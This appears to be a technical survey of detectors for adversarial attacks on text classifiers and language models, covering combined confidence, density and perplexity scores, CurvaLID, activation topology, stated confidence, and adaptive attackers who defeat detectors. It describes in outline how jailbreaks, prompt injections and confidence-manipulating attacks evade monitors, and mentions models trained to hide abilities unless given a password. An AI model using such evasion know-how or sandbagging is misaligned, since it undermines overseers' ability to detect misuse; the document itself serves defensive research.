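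The researchers who ran these tests were also evaluating their own detectors. When Yoo and colleagues introduced RDE, it had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model. In each of the later studies that introduced ADDMU, CASN and RTD-Guard, RDE did worse on average than the new detector.

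## What does each signal add to the others?

Perplexity, confidence and probes that edit the text tend to fail on different attacks, so a detector that uses several of them can catch more kinds of attack. It is less certain that density adds much to a confidence score. Combining the two helps find a classifier's ordinary mistakes on some datasets, but no published study appears to have tested the combination on adversarial text.

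### Joining two detectors

Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of attacks and raise false alarms on 5% of clean texts. An operator could flag a text if either detector flags it, or only if both do. The combined detection and false alarm rates depend on how often the two detectors flag the same texts.

| Overlap between the detectors | Attacks, either flags | Attacks, both flag | False alarms, either flags | False alarms, both flag |
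|---|---|---|---|---|
| They flag the same texts | 70 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| They are independent | 91 | 49 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If two detectors each miss 30% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of attacks, and at least one catches the other 91%. If they flag the same texts, the second detector adds nothing. To see where a real pair lies between these cases, a researcher can measure the share of one detector's missed attacks that the other catches. That share would be 70% for independent detectors and zero for identical ones. The overlap in false alarms should be measured separately, because the best partner catches different attacks but wrongly flags the same clean texts.

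The rise from 70% to 91% overstates the benefit, since false alarms nearly double. A single detector with a looser threshold would catch about 81% of attacks at 9.75% false alarms, if its scores follow bell curves with the same spread for clean and attacked texts. For a fair comparison, the operator can tighten both thresholds until the "either" rule gives 5% false alarms again. The pair then catches about 83%, compared with 70% for one detector. Adding the two scores and setting one threshold on the sum would catch about 92% at the same false-alarm rate, because the sum also picks out texts that are moderately suspicious on both counts.

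When attacks are rare, it may be more useful to flag a text only if both detectors flag it. If one text in a hundred is an attack, about 12% of a single detector's flags are correct. With two independent detectors, that share falls to 9% if a flag from either one is enough. It rises to 66% if both must flag the text, but half of the attacks are then missed.

### The gain from a combined score

Overlap counts depend on where the operator sets the thresholds, so a researcher may also want to compare the AUROC of the combined score with that of each signal alone. Suppose two signals separate attacks from clean texts equally well, with group averages $d$ standard deviations apart, and have correlation $\rho$ within each group. For bell-shaped scores, the separation of their sum is

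$$d_{\text{sum}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

In tests by Yin and colleagues, maximum probability and the density detector RDE each had an average AUROC of about 0.87 on standard attacks. Adding the two scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.94 if they were independent, but only to 0.88 if their correlation were 0.8. The benefit of combining them therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation, which can't be worked out from the separate AUROCs.

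Yin and colleagues measured the gain from combining the two scores inside ADDMU, one from masking random words and the other from switching off random units of the model. In practice the second also masks a few words, so the two overlap somewhat. ADDMU combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling statistical tests. It converts each score into the share of clean texts that score at least as high, then multiplies the two shares. A text in the top 10% on both scores gets $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. A text in the top 5% on one score but at the median on the other gets $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, which is less suspicious.

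The table gives detection rates (%) for attacks on BERT at a 10% false-alarm rate, averaged over the same 16 combinations of dataset and attack as before.

| Score | Standard attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| Switched-off units | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| Both (ADDMU) | 73.5 | 65.8 |

On standard attacks, the combination caught 3.6 points more than the better single score. On high-confidence attacks, it caught slightly less than switching off units alone, mainly because of SNLI, the sentence-pair task. On high-confidence typo attacks in SNLI, masking words caught 13.9%, switching off units caught 60.7% and the combination caught 44.9%. Fisher's method gives both scores equal weight, so a signal that fails on an attack weakens the combined score even when the other signal works. A classifier could learn better weights, but it would need examples of that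 attack.

### Density among texts of equal confidence

A researcher can test whether density adds information to confidence by pairing each attacked text with a clean text on which the victim model is equally confident, then computing density's AUROC on these pairs alone. Confidence would score 0.5 because the pairs are matched on it, so any higher score for density would show that it adds information.

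The high-confidence attacks come closest to such a test, since their average confidence was meant to match that of clean texts. On these attacks against BERT, RDE's AUROC averaged 0.83 and maximum probability's averaged 0.81. Maximum probability should have scored about 0.5 if the two groups had matched, so RDE's score is weaker evidence for density than it would otherwise be.

Two groups of texts can have the same average confidence even if confidence is distributed differently within each group. Suppose a model averages about 95% confidence on 100 clean reviews, with 99% on 90 of them and 60% on the other 10, which are ambiguous. If it is 95% confident about every attacked review, the averages match, but a detector that flags everything below 97% would catch every attack and wrongly flag 10% of the clean reviews. The 0.83 for RDE may therefore reflect differences in confidence that remained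 after the matching.

The detection rates show that density and confidence are not interchangeable. On high-confidence attacks on SNLI, RDE caught 39% on average and maximum probability caught 23%, so density must have caught at least 16 attacks in a hundred that confidence missed. On Yelp restaurant reviews, RDE caught 49% and maximum probability caught 64%, so confidence must have caught some that density missed. A combined score might still not beat the better signal on either dataset, because the weaker signal may catch no attacks that the better one misses.

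Yin and colleagues also added a probe to density by averaging RDE's score over randomly masked copies of the text. Whether this helped depended on the victim model, though they describe the averaged version as generally better. With BERT, the detection rate rose from 45.2% to 53.7% on high-confidence attacks but fell from 63.6% to 62.4% on standard ones. With RoBERTa, which they tested on two of the four datasets, it fell from 45.9% to 43.7% on high-confidence attacks and from 72.1% to 55.0% on standard ones.

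### Density and confidence on ordinary mistakes

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) combines density with confidence for selective classification, in which a classifier passes its least reliable predictions to a person. Its premise is that mistakes have two sources. Some texts are unlike the training data, and a density score should detect these. Others resemble the training data but are ambiguous, such as a comment that some readers find toxic and others don't. These lie near the decision boundary, so low confidence should identify them.

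Their method, HUQ, works with ranks, because a density and a probability are on different scales. Let $R_D(x)$ and $R_C(x)$ be the ranks of a text by density and by confidence within a reference set, with the most suspicious text ranked highest. HUQ treats three groups of texts differently:

- If the embedding is typical and the model is confident, HUQ ranks the text by confidence among typical texts only, which keeps its score low.
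- If the embedding is typical but the model is uncertain, HUQ uses $R_C(x)$.
- If the embedding is not typical, HUQ uses the weighted average $(1-\alpha)\,R_D(x) + \alpha\,R_C(x)$.

The weight $\alpha$ and the two cut-offs come from validation data. The next table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for BERT, with RDE as the density score. The curve shows how errors build up as the classifier classifies more texts, starting with the least uncertain. Lower values are better, but only figures in the same row are comparable because the scale differs between datasets.

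| Dataset | Confidence | Density | HUQ | HUQ against the better single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 21.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 | No change |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 76.4 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 0.1% lower |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 72.9 | 74.0 | 68.7 | 5.8% lower |
| Twitter (toxicity) | 896.7 | 1,033.5 | 885.7 | 1.2% lower |
| ImplicitHate (toxicity) | 441.4 | 445.2 | 424.3 | 3.9% lower |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 342.6 | 331.1 | 289.7 | 12.5% lower |
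| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 495.3 | 470.4 | 476.8 | 1.4% higher |
| Amazon | 4,050.2 | 6,299.2 | 4,046.1 | 0.1% lower |

Only the gain on 20 Newsgroups is clearly larger than the variation between the five training runs behind each figure. With ELECTRA in place of BERT, 20 Newsgroups again showed the largest gain, about 15%, while HUQ did slightly worse than the better single score on four of the eight datasets. HUQ's more dependable benefit is that it protects against relying on the weaker signal. Density was far better than confidence on ParaDetox and far worse on Amazon, and HUQ came close to the better one both times, partly because tuning allows it to use only one signal. On ParaDetox its result is identical to density's, which suggests that the tuning chose density alone.

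These mistakes occurred naturally, without an attack. A successful attack also produces a mistake, so a score that ranks mistakes well should catch some attacks. But HUQ gives its lowest scores to texts with a typical embedding and a confident prediction, so an attack that produced both would rank among the safest inputs. HUQ could help most when the model is confidently wrong about a text whose embedding lies in a sparse region, where density can outweigh confidence.

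A later comparison raises doubts about how well the combination would work on unfamiliar text. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a multilingual version of BERT to sort sentences into simple and complex. HUQ with Mahalanobis distance was consistently good at ranking the classifier's errors, but its scores were poorly calibrated. Ranks can be expected to be poorly calibrated, because half of the texts always land in the upper half however accurate the model is. This matters little for a detector that needs only the order.

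When Khallaf and Sharoff tested the classifier on other sources and languages, withholding the least reliable predictions helped less. Distance-based scores became erratic and sometimes made the results worse. Plain confidence also became less reliable. The scores that held up best came from averaging the model's predictions over repeated runs, each with random units switched off.

The combination adds little computing time where density is already in use. HUQ took about as long as Mahalanobis distance alone, 5.8 seconds per test fold, compared with 1.6 seconds for confidence and 21.1 seconds for the scores that switch off units.

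### Perplexity as an outside signal

Density and confidence both come from the victim model, so an attack that defeats one may well defeat the other. Perplexity comes from a separate language model and is less likely to fail on the same texts. It was the weakest score on average in the STAKEOUT tests by Colombo and colleagues, but it made fewer errors than Mahalanobis distance on two attacks: a genetic attack called IGA, and DeepWordBug, whose misspellings make a text improbable under a language model. On these attacks it was also competitive with halfspace-mass depth, the best score overall.

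Colombo and colleagues suggest that combining different types of score could produce stronger detectors, but they did not test this. Results on high-confidence attacks offer some support. Of the five detectors compared earlier with maximum probability, only perplexity caught more high-confidence attacks than standard ones. The extra edits needed to raise the model's confidence probably also made the text more awkward. Perplexity is weak on average, but it could still be useful in a combination because it improves when stronger signals fail.

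### Probes that fail on different attacks

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) shows most clearly how two signals can cover different attacks. Khan and Akhil P attacked Laya, an open decision model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. Software can then act on the most probable option without a person reading the text. They applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 synthetic items. Some edits inserted a sentence naming the answer the attacker wanted. Others used invisible or look-alike Unicode characters, or flooded the text with irrelevant sentences. They kept some families of attack out of the design of every defence, to test the defences on attacks they had not been built for.

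The study compares six signals that need no labelled data. Three are confidence signals computed from a single model output: one minus the top probability, one minus the margin, and entropy. The other three are probes that change the input and measure the effect. None of the six uses the model's embeddings, so the study does not test geometry. The table gives AUROC for a fine-tuned version of Laya, averaged over the attacks in each group. Each successful attack is compared with the same item before the edit.

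| Signal | Attacks available to the designers | Unseen sentence attacks | Unseen Unicode edits and floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Change when the options are in reverse order | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Change when the option names are deleted from the text | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Largest change when one sentence is removed | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

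Deleting the option names worked very well on sentence attacks because those attacks depend on naming an option. Inserted commands that named no option produced the attacker's answer on only 2% of items. Unicode edits and most floods don't rely on an option name, so deleting the names leaves the damage in place and the signal detects these attacks no better than chance.

Confidence has the opposite weakness. It detected Unicode edits and floods fairly well but often missed inserted sentences, because the model gave wrong answers with high confidence. In one family of unseen sentence attacks, the median confidence in the wrong answers was 0.97, and 69% of them had a confidence above 0.9. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed most of these errors.

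Khan and Akhil P conclude that no single signal covers both kinds of attack, but they report no combined score. As a rough estimate, if deletion and top probability were independent and normally distributed, adding them with equal weight would give an AUROC of about 0.93 on sentence attacks and 0.74 on Unicode edits and floods. On each kind of attack, the sum would do worse than the stronger signal but far better than the weaker one, which scores 0.46 or 0.69 depending on the attack. Adding the signals would therefore be a good choice for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

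False alarms could undo part of the benefit of combining signals. The researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks, then applied it to an unfamiliar list of options and to texts in other languages. The false-alarm rate rose to 8% for deletion, 14% for removing sentences, 15% for top probability and 18% for reversing the options. An operator who flagged a text on either deletion or top probability would therefore get between 15% and 23% false alarms, compared with at most 10% on familiar tasks. A combined detector therefore needs its own threshold, set on the combined score.

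The signals also differed in how useful they were for choosing which inputs to withhold. The model answered 67.7% of a mixture of clean and attacked items correctly. Withholding the fifth of inputs that looked most suspicious raised accuracy on the rest to 79.5% with deletion and 73.4% with top probability, but only to 67.9% with sentence removal. These figures come from synthetic items and a small number of handwritten attacks, so the differences between signals are more informative than the exact rates.

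### Confidence as a check on another detector

A second signal can also cancel false alarms. Rusert's RedHerring edits make a detector flag a text that the classifier still labels correctly. Averaged over four datasets, they reduced detector accuracy by 38.7 points for WDR, 62.3 points for FGWS and 39.0 points for UAPAD, which uses a universal perturbation. The classifier's accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average. Because the labels were right, most of the flags were false alarms for a moderator's purposes. Detector accuracy fell most on short texts. WDR lost 54.5 points on SST-2 but 20.3 on the much longer IMDB reviews.

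False alarms like these can make people ignore a detector. Rusert gave three annotators the text, the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and asked whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unmodified texts, 67% of texts attacked with PWWS and 41% of the RedHerring texts. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another, and each group had just 40 texts.

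The confidence check is a version of the "both" rule, since a flag stands only if the classifier's confidence is also low. RedHerring edits leave confidence high, whereas an ordinary attack usually lowers it. On news items, with a cut-off of about 0.9, the check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, so false alarms fell from about 65% to 17%, close to FGWS's rate on unedited news items without the check. The check also reduced FGWS's detection of PWWS attacks by about eight points.

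That is a good trade-off for a defender who expects both kinds of text. However, it has been shown only on news items, and only for FGWS and WDR, which gained somewhat less. Testing on harmless edits like CheckList's could show how much the check helps with ordinary writing. Neither detector uses density, so the result does not show whether confidence would be as useful a check on a geometric detector.

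The check also depends on attacks leaving confidence low. Against attacks that must reach 90% confidence, a cut-off of 0.9 would cancel every correct flag. An attacker can cause this problem without aiming for high confidence. In the sentence attacks on Laya with a median confidence of 0.97, the same cut-off would have cancelled any correct flags on 69% of the wrong answers.

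## Do these signals work on prompts to large language models?

In several published tests, geometric detectors separate attack prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. But the two groups usually come from different datasets, so a detector may be picking up differences in topic, length or style instead of the attack. Confidence is harder to carry over from classifiers because a chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, and the confidence it states in words hardly changes under ordinary attacks. In models that answer questions about images, an attacker can also change the model's internal confidence without changing its answer.

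### What changes when the output is open text

Most of this research concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label flips, but for a chatbot someone has to judge whether the reply does what the attacker wanted. A collection of jailbreaks may therefore include many that fail against the model being protected. Jailbreaks can also be written from scratch, in which case there is no clean original to pair them with, and researchers have to take their harmless prompts from elsewhere.

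Confidence is also ambiguous for a language model, because the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A 100-token reply comes with 100 separate distributions, many of which concern wording more than content. Some researchers therefore ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Others train probes, small classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

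Geometric signals need less adaptation because the activations at a prompt's last token can serve as the prompt's embedding. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance between a model's activations and those for benign prompts, continuing as the model generates its reply. It compares benign prompts, openly malicious requests and jailbreaks. The openly malicious requests are a useful control because a detector that flags them as often as jailbreaks may only be detecting harmful topics.

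### How CurvaLID measures a prompt

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, present a geometric detector that never consults the chatbot it protects:

1. A pretrained model such as RoBERTa turns each word of the prompt into a vector.
2. A small convolutional network processes the vectors. The researchers trained it to tell which of four collections of harmless prompts a text came from.
3. The network's last hidden layer represents the whole prompt as 128 numbers. CurvaLID estimates the LID of this vector and calls the result PromptLID.
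4. From each of the two earlier layers, which still hold a sequence of vectors, it computes an average curvature called TextCurv.
5. A second network, trained on harmless and adversarial prompts, classifies the prompt from these three numbers.

PromptLID uses a simpler estimate than the logarithmic one. If $\mu$ is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $w$ is the distance to the farthest of them, then

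$$\text{PromptLID} = \frac{\mu}{w-\mu}.$$

For the two sets of distances used earlier to illustrate LID, this gives 3.4 and 22.5, almost the same as the logarithmic estimates of 3.5 and 22.6. (The paper's formal definition also multiplies the ratio by $k$, but its pseudocode doesn't, and the reported values are more plausible without it.)

TextCurv takes two consecutive vectors $u$ and $v$ and divides the angle $\theta$ between them by the sum of their inverse lengths:

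$$\text{TextCurv} = \frac{\theta}{\frac{1}{\lVert u \rVert} + \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert}}.$$

Two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) have a TextCurv of 1.05. If both lengths double, it rises to 2.09, whereas doubling the size of an ordinary curve halves its curvature. Yung and colleagues chose a denominator that makes TextCurv increase with length because they assume that longer vectors carry more meaning. Their theorem covers only the angle, so TextCurv is better understood as an angle weighted by vector length than as curvature in the usual sense.

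### What CurvaLID found

The main test used 1,200 harmless prompts, 300 each from Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, which are collections of questions and instructions. The 1,319 adversarial prompts came from SAP and DAN, which are collections of written jailbreaks; GCG, which adds a machine-generated string to harmful requests; and MathAttack, which alters school maths problems so that models get them wrong.

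PromptLID averaged 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. Under the formula, a value of 19.5 means the average neighbour is 95% as far away as the farthest one, and a value of 3.5 means it is 78% as far. The full detector caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. PromptLID alone was 95.8% accurate, while TextCurv from either layer alone was 78.3% accurate.

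LID did not work when Yung and colleagues treated each word as a point, looked for its neighbours within the same prompt, and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Type | Average word-level LID | Without common words and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Harmless | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| MMLU | Harmless | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Harmless | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Harmless | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| SAP | Adversarial | 12.1 | 7.3 |
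| DAN | Adversarial | 24.5 | 7.2 |
| MathAttack | Adversarial | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| GCG | Adversarial | 8.4 | 6.2 |

DAN's average is high because of a few extreme values (its standard deviation was 245). In most of the datasets, the nearest neighbours were usually punctuation marks or words like "the", which reveal little about an attack. Removing them made the estimates steadier, but the two groups still overlapped. Estimating the dimension of all the words in a prompt together worked no better, because the estimate mostly tracked the prompt's length (correlation 0.92).

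### Topic, length and style

PromptLID may work better because the researchers trained the convolutional network to sort four collections of harmless prompts, which should pull each collection into a compact group. A prompt unlike any of them could then be far from every group, where its neighbours are all at similar distances and its LID is high. Harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind might be there too. TextCurv also depends on this training. Its average was only about 10% higher for adversarial prompts on the original word vectors, but 41% higher after the network's first layer.

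The adversarial prompts differ from the harmless ones in obvious ways. All 349 GCG prompts use one universal string, so a detector could learn to recognize that string. After Yung and colleagues removed common words, the most frequent neighbours in MathAttack included "apples", "sold" and "bought", while those in MMLU included "mortgage", "contract" and "deed". The main test doesn't include the unaltered maths problems, which would have been an ideal control.

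The test on other languages has a similar problem. CurvaLID was 99.4% accurate on harmful prompts in nine languages, but the harmless prompts came from the same four English collections, so a program that only identified the language could have done as well.

When Yung and colleagues built their detector using only Orca and MMLU as harmless data and tested it on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, the false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. The detector still passed 94% of the unfamiliar harmless prompts, so it was not simply flagging everything new. But these prompts also came from benchmarks, and they may differ less from the training prompts than real messages do. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the false alarm rate rose well above the intended rate on real users' prompts.

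To check for an effect of length, the researchers removed harmless prompts shorter than the median of 106 characters. Accuracy hardly changed, at 99.0%, which rules out a detector that flags everything but very short prompts. But removing these prompts doesn't match the harmless prompts and jailbreaks on length, and jailbreaks can be much longer than 106 characters.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation for CurvaLID's results. When a language model reordered the words of the adversarial prompts, CurvaLID still flagged 98.7% of them. Yung and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but warn that reordering may have stopped the attacks from working. If it did, CurvaLID was recognizing how such prompts are written, regardless of whether they could still harm the model.

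The most encouraging result comes from a check similar to CheckList's typo test. When each sentence of the harmless prompts contained one misspelled word, CurvaLID wrongly flagged 1.5% of the prompts, so it does not seem to mistake ordinary typos for attacks.

The comparison with other defences provides little evidence about geometry itself, because Yung and colleagues ran neither a perplexity nor a confidence detector on their own prompts. They copied the other defences' results from earlier papers, most of which report how often attacks still succeeded. They also tested versions of CurvaLID that don't learn from adversarial prompts. One using LOF caught 84.0% of attacks with 4.7% false alarms.

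### The shape of many activations

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (*The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, 2025) look for geometric differences inside the language model itself. They use persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. The method joins points that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and records, as $\epsilon$ grows, when separate pieces merge and when loops appear and fill in. For example, if the points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides connect at $\epsilon = 1$, forming one piece with a loop. The diagonals connect at $\epsilon \approx 1.41$, and the loop fills in.

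Fay and colleagues applied this to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point was the activation vector for a prompt's last token. For prompt injection, they compared clean inputs with ones that contained a hidden instruction. They also tested two models trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

Activations from attacked inputs were generally more spread out. Their points merged at larger distances, and they formed fewer loops, which persisted over a wider range of distances. The researchers call this pattern topological compression. In the largest model, however, the number of loops showed no consistent trend across layers.

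A simple classifier using these shape measurements separated clean from injected inputs perfectly in every model. However, it classified clouds of 4,096 activations, not individual prompts. A score that differs by only a tenth of a standard deviation between clean and attacked prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.53 on single prompts, but above 0.999 when averaged over 4,096 independent prompts. The training and test clouds must also have shared many prompts, because for each layer the researchers drew 64 clean and 64 attacked clouds, more than 500,000 activations in total, from a dataset of about 62,000 examples.

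Single prompts were easy to classify without topology. On Mistral 7B, a standard linear classifier was at least 99.5% accurate on individual activations at all five layers tested. Fay and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to describe how the two groups differ, which is fairer than claiming that it detects attacks better.

In the middle layers, the activations around prompts with an injected instruction spread more evenly in different directions than those around clean prompts, both when the model carried out the instruction and when it ignored it. When the model refused the instruction, the spread was less even than for clean prompts. A more even spread therefore does not necessarily mean that the injection succeeded.

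### When a model states its confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests the confidence that models state in their answers, such as "80%". Standard adversarial edits to film reviews made models less accurate but lowered their stated confidence by at most 5%. A detector that flagged low stated confidence would therefore miss most of these attacks.

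The wording of the request for confidence often mattered more than the attack. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 87% when the model was asked for it directly and 61% when it was asked to rate each step of its reasoning. Attacks designed to lower stated confidence had a smaller average effect on two stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, reducing it by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The attacks also changed many answers.

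Stated confidence also seems a poor basis for the confidence-shift methods that work on classifiers. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from a question in order of importance, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the question gone. But the answers changed more often as they removed more words. A detector that deletes words might therefore work better if it checked whether the answer changes, much as RS&V does with a classifier's label.

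Rewording the prompt was no more helpful. Obadinma and Zhu tried two defences on Llama-3-8B: paraphrasing the prompt and making random changes to it. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model's stated confidence changed more often for unattacked prompts than for attacked ones. A perplexity filter also missed most of the attacks tested, which the researchers had designed to read naturally.

### Confidence inside the model

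Internal probabilities may be more informative if the detector tracks how they change over the course of the prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the next token at each position and measures the entropy of each prediction. Average entropy was similar for safe prompts and jailbreaks, but entropy tended to move steadily in one direction over the course of a jailbreak prompt.

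The study measures this trend with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of positions at which entropy rises minus the share at which it falls. Entropies of 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.5 give 0.67. The same values in the order 2.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.2 give −0.33, so the average alone would miss the pattern. The trend may partly reflect length or structure, since later words in a long prompt have more context to predict them from. Harmless prompts of the same length would therefore be an important control.

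An attacker may also be able to manipulate a model's internal confidence directly. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They made small changes to an image that altered the model's confidence in its answer without changing a single character of the answer.

The tests covered seven confidence measures on four models and three sets of questions, 84 combinations in all. Before the attack, the median AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower in every case, so the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations. This attacker knew which answers were correct, but an attacker without that knowledge still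 pushed the median below 0.5 for the two measures tested.

Such an attack made one confidence filter accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The filter's threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images.

A separate model that checked the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to it. The checker's average AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images altered to fool the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could see the checker's scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to the checker.

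These results do not necessarily carry over to text. The attacker needed full access to the answering model and could adjust pixels by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. The effect was also weaker for long answers, where the probes stayed above chance on two of the four models. The study does show that a model's confidence can change even when its answer stays the same.

### Comparing the signals on the same inputs

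No published study appears to compare geometry, perplexity and confidence on the same text prompts. *SALLIE* (2026) comes close to comparing the first two, since it tests a detector based on a model's activations alongside GPT-2 perplexity. One of its other baselines, which needs examples of attacks, measures whether a prompt's activations lie closer to the average benign prompt or to the average attack, across 24 layers.

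In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare geometry with confidence, but on models that match images with text. CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The MCM baseline applies softmax to these similarities and uses the highest probability as a confidence score. GeoDetect instead compares the image's embedding with those of clean images. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The model ALBEF also combines the image and text into a fused embedding.

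| Score | CLIP, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, fused embedding attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (confidence) | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.630 |
| LID | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.788 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.668 |

Geometry usually did better, often by a wide margin. However, the attacks were designed to disturb an embedding, which favours detectors that inspect the same embedding. When the attack targeted the fused embedding instead, all the scores fell, and distance to the nearest neighbours was barely better than chance.

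This is only indirect evidence about text prompts, because the attacks changed at most one token of text and the detectors mainly looked for altered images.

GeoDetect's results against attackers who know about it are mixed, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe it as robust to them. On a set of captioned photographs, such an attack cut the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.998 to 0.514 with ALBEF, and that of LID from 0.994 to 0.316 with one version of CLIP. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) similarly reports that when attackers adapt to the detector, jailbreaks and benign text prompts become effectively inseparable in any single layer. Its detector therefore tracks how the ranking of a prompt's nearest benign neighbours changes from layer to layer.

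## What can detection guarantee against an attacker who knows the detector?

None of the text detectors described so far has a guarantee against an attacker who knows how it works. In the few tests defenders have run against such attackers, some detectors weakened slightly and others failed almost completely. A guarantee is also hard to get because, mathematically, a detector that no small edit could defeat would yield a classifier that no edit half that size could fool. Detection can still increase the effort an attack takes and make it easier to notice.

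### What the attacker knows

Researchers test detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Static | The victim model only |
| Partly informed | The victim model and the detector's general method, but not its fitted values |
| With access to the detector | The detector's verdicts on trial texts |
| Fully informed | Every parameter of the model and the detector, though not the outcome of future random draws |

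The meanings of labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" vary from paper to paper, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer to list exactly what the attacker has access to. They think that in a credible test the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query it. They also object to artificial limits on computing power, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds just as often.

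A static test says little about the other three attackers because it measures something different. Let $B(x)$ be all the permitted edits of a text $x$ that the victim model mislabels. A static attack picks one member of $B(x)$ without regard to the detector, and the detection rate is the share of these picks that the detector flags. An adaptive attacker needs only one member of $B(x)$ that the detector passes. To stop that attacker, the detector has to satisfy

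$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') > \gamma.$$

Suppose a detector catches 98% of static attacks, and each mislabelled version of a review has an independent 2% chance of passing. If there are 35 such versions, the chance that the detector flags them all is about 49%. With 200 versions, it is under 2%. Real versions of a review resemble one another, so their scores are not independent and the true chances of flagging them all would be higher. But there can be far more than 200 versions, since ten replaceable words with five synonyms each give about 60 million combinations.

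Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors of adversarial images and found ways past all of them. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors measured were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

### The LID detector and confident mistakes

The clearest failure of a geometric detector came from an attack that used no knowledge of the detector. Athalye and colleagues tested the LID detector that Ma and colleagues built for images, using adversarial images that left the classifier highly confident in the wrong label. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images, so it did barely better than flagging images at random.

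Ma and colleagues had run their own adaptive test, in which the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the attack's search had failed. An image's LID depends on its nearest neighbours, which change as the image changes, so the search kept moving in unhelpful directions. The test placed no limit on how far an image could change, and a working attack should always succeed under those conditions, so the zero success rate was a sign of a faulty test. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant LID as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence.

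Lu and colleagues measured how LID's performance changes with the attack's confidence. Their attack has a confidence setting, which is the margin in logits by which the wrong label must beat every other label. They trained a separate LID detector on attacks at each of five settings, and another on a mixture of all five. The table gives detection rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

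| Required lead of the wrong label | Detector trained at that setting | Detector trained on all settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 40 | 40.4 | 41.7 |

A detector trained on confident attacks still missed most of them, and adding confident attacks to the training mixture halved the detection rate for unconfident ones. LID was still of some use, since its AUROC stayed above 0.8 throughout. It did better here than in the test by Athalye and colleagues, probably because these detectors were trained on attacks of the same kind.

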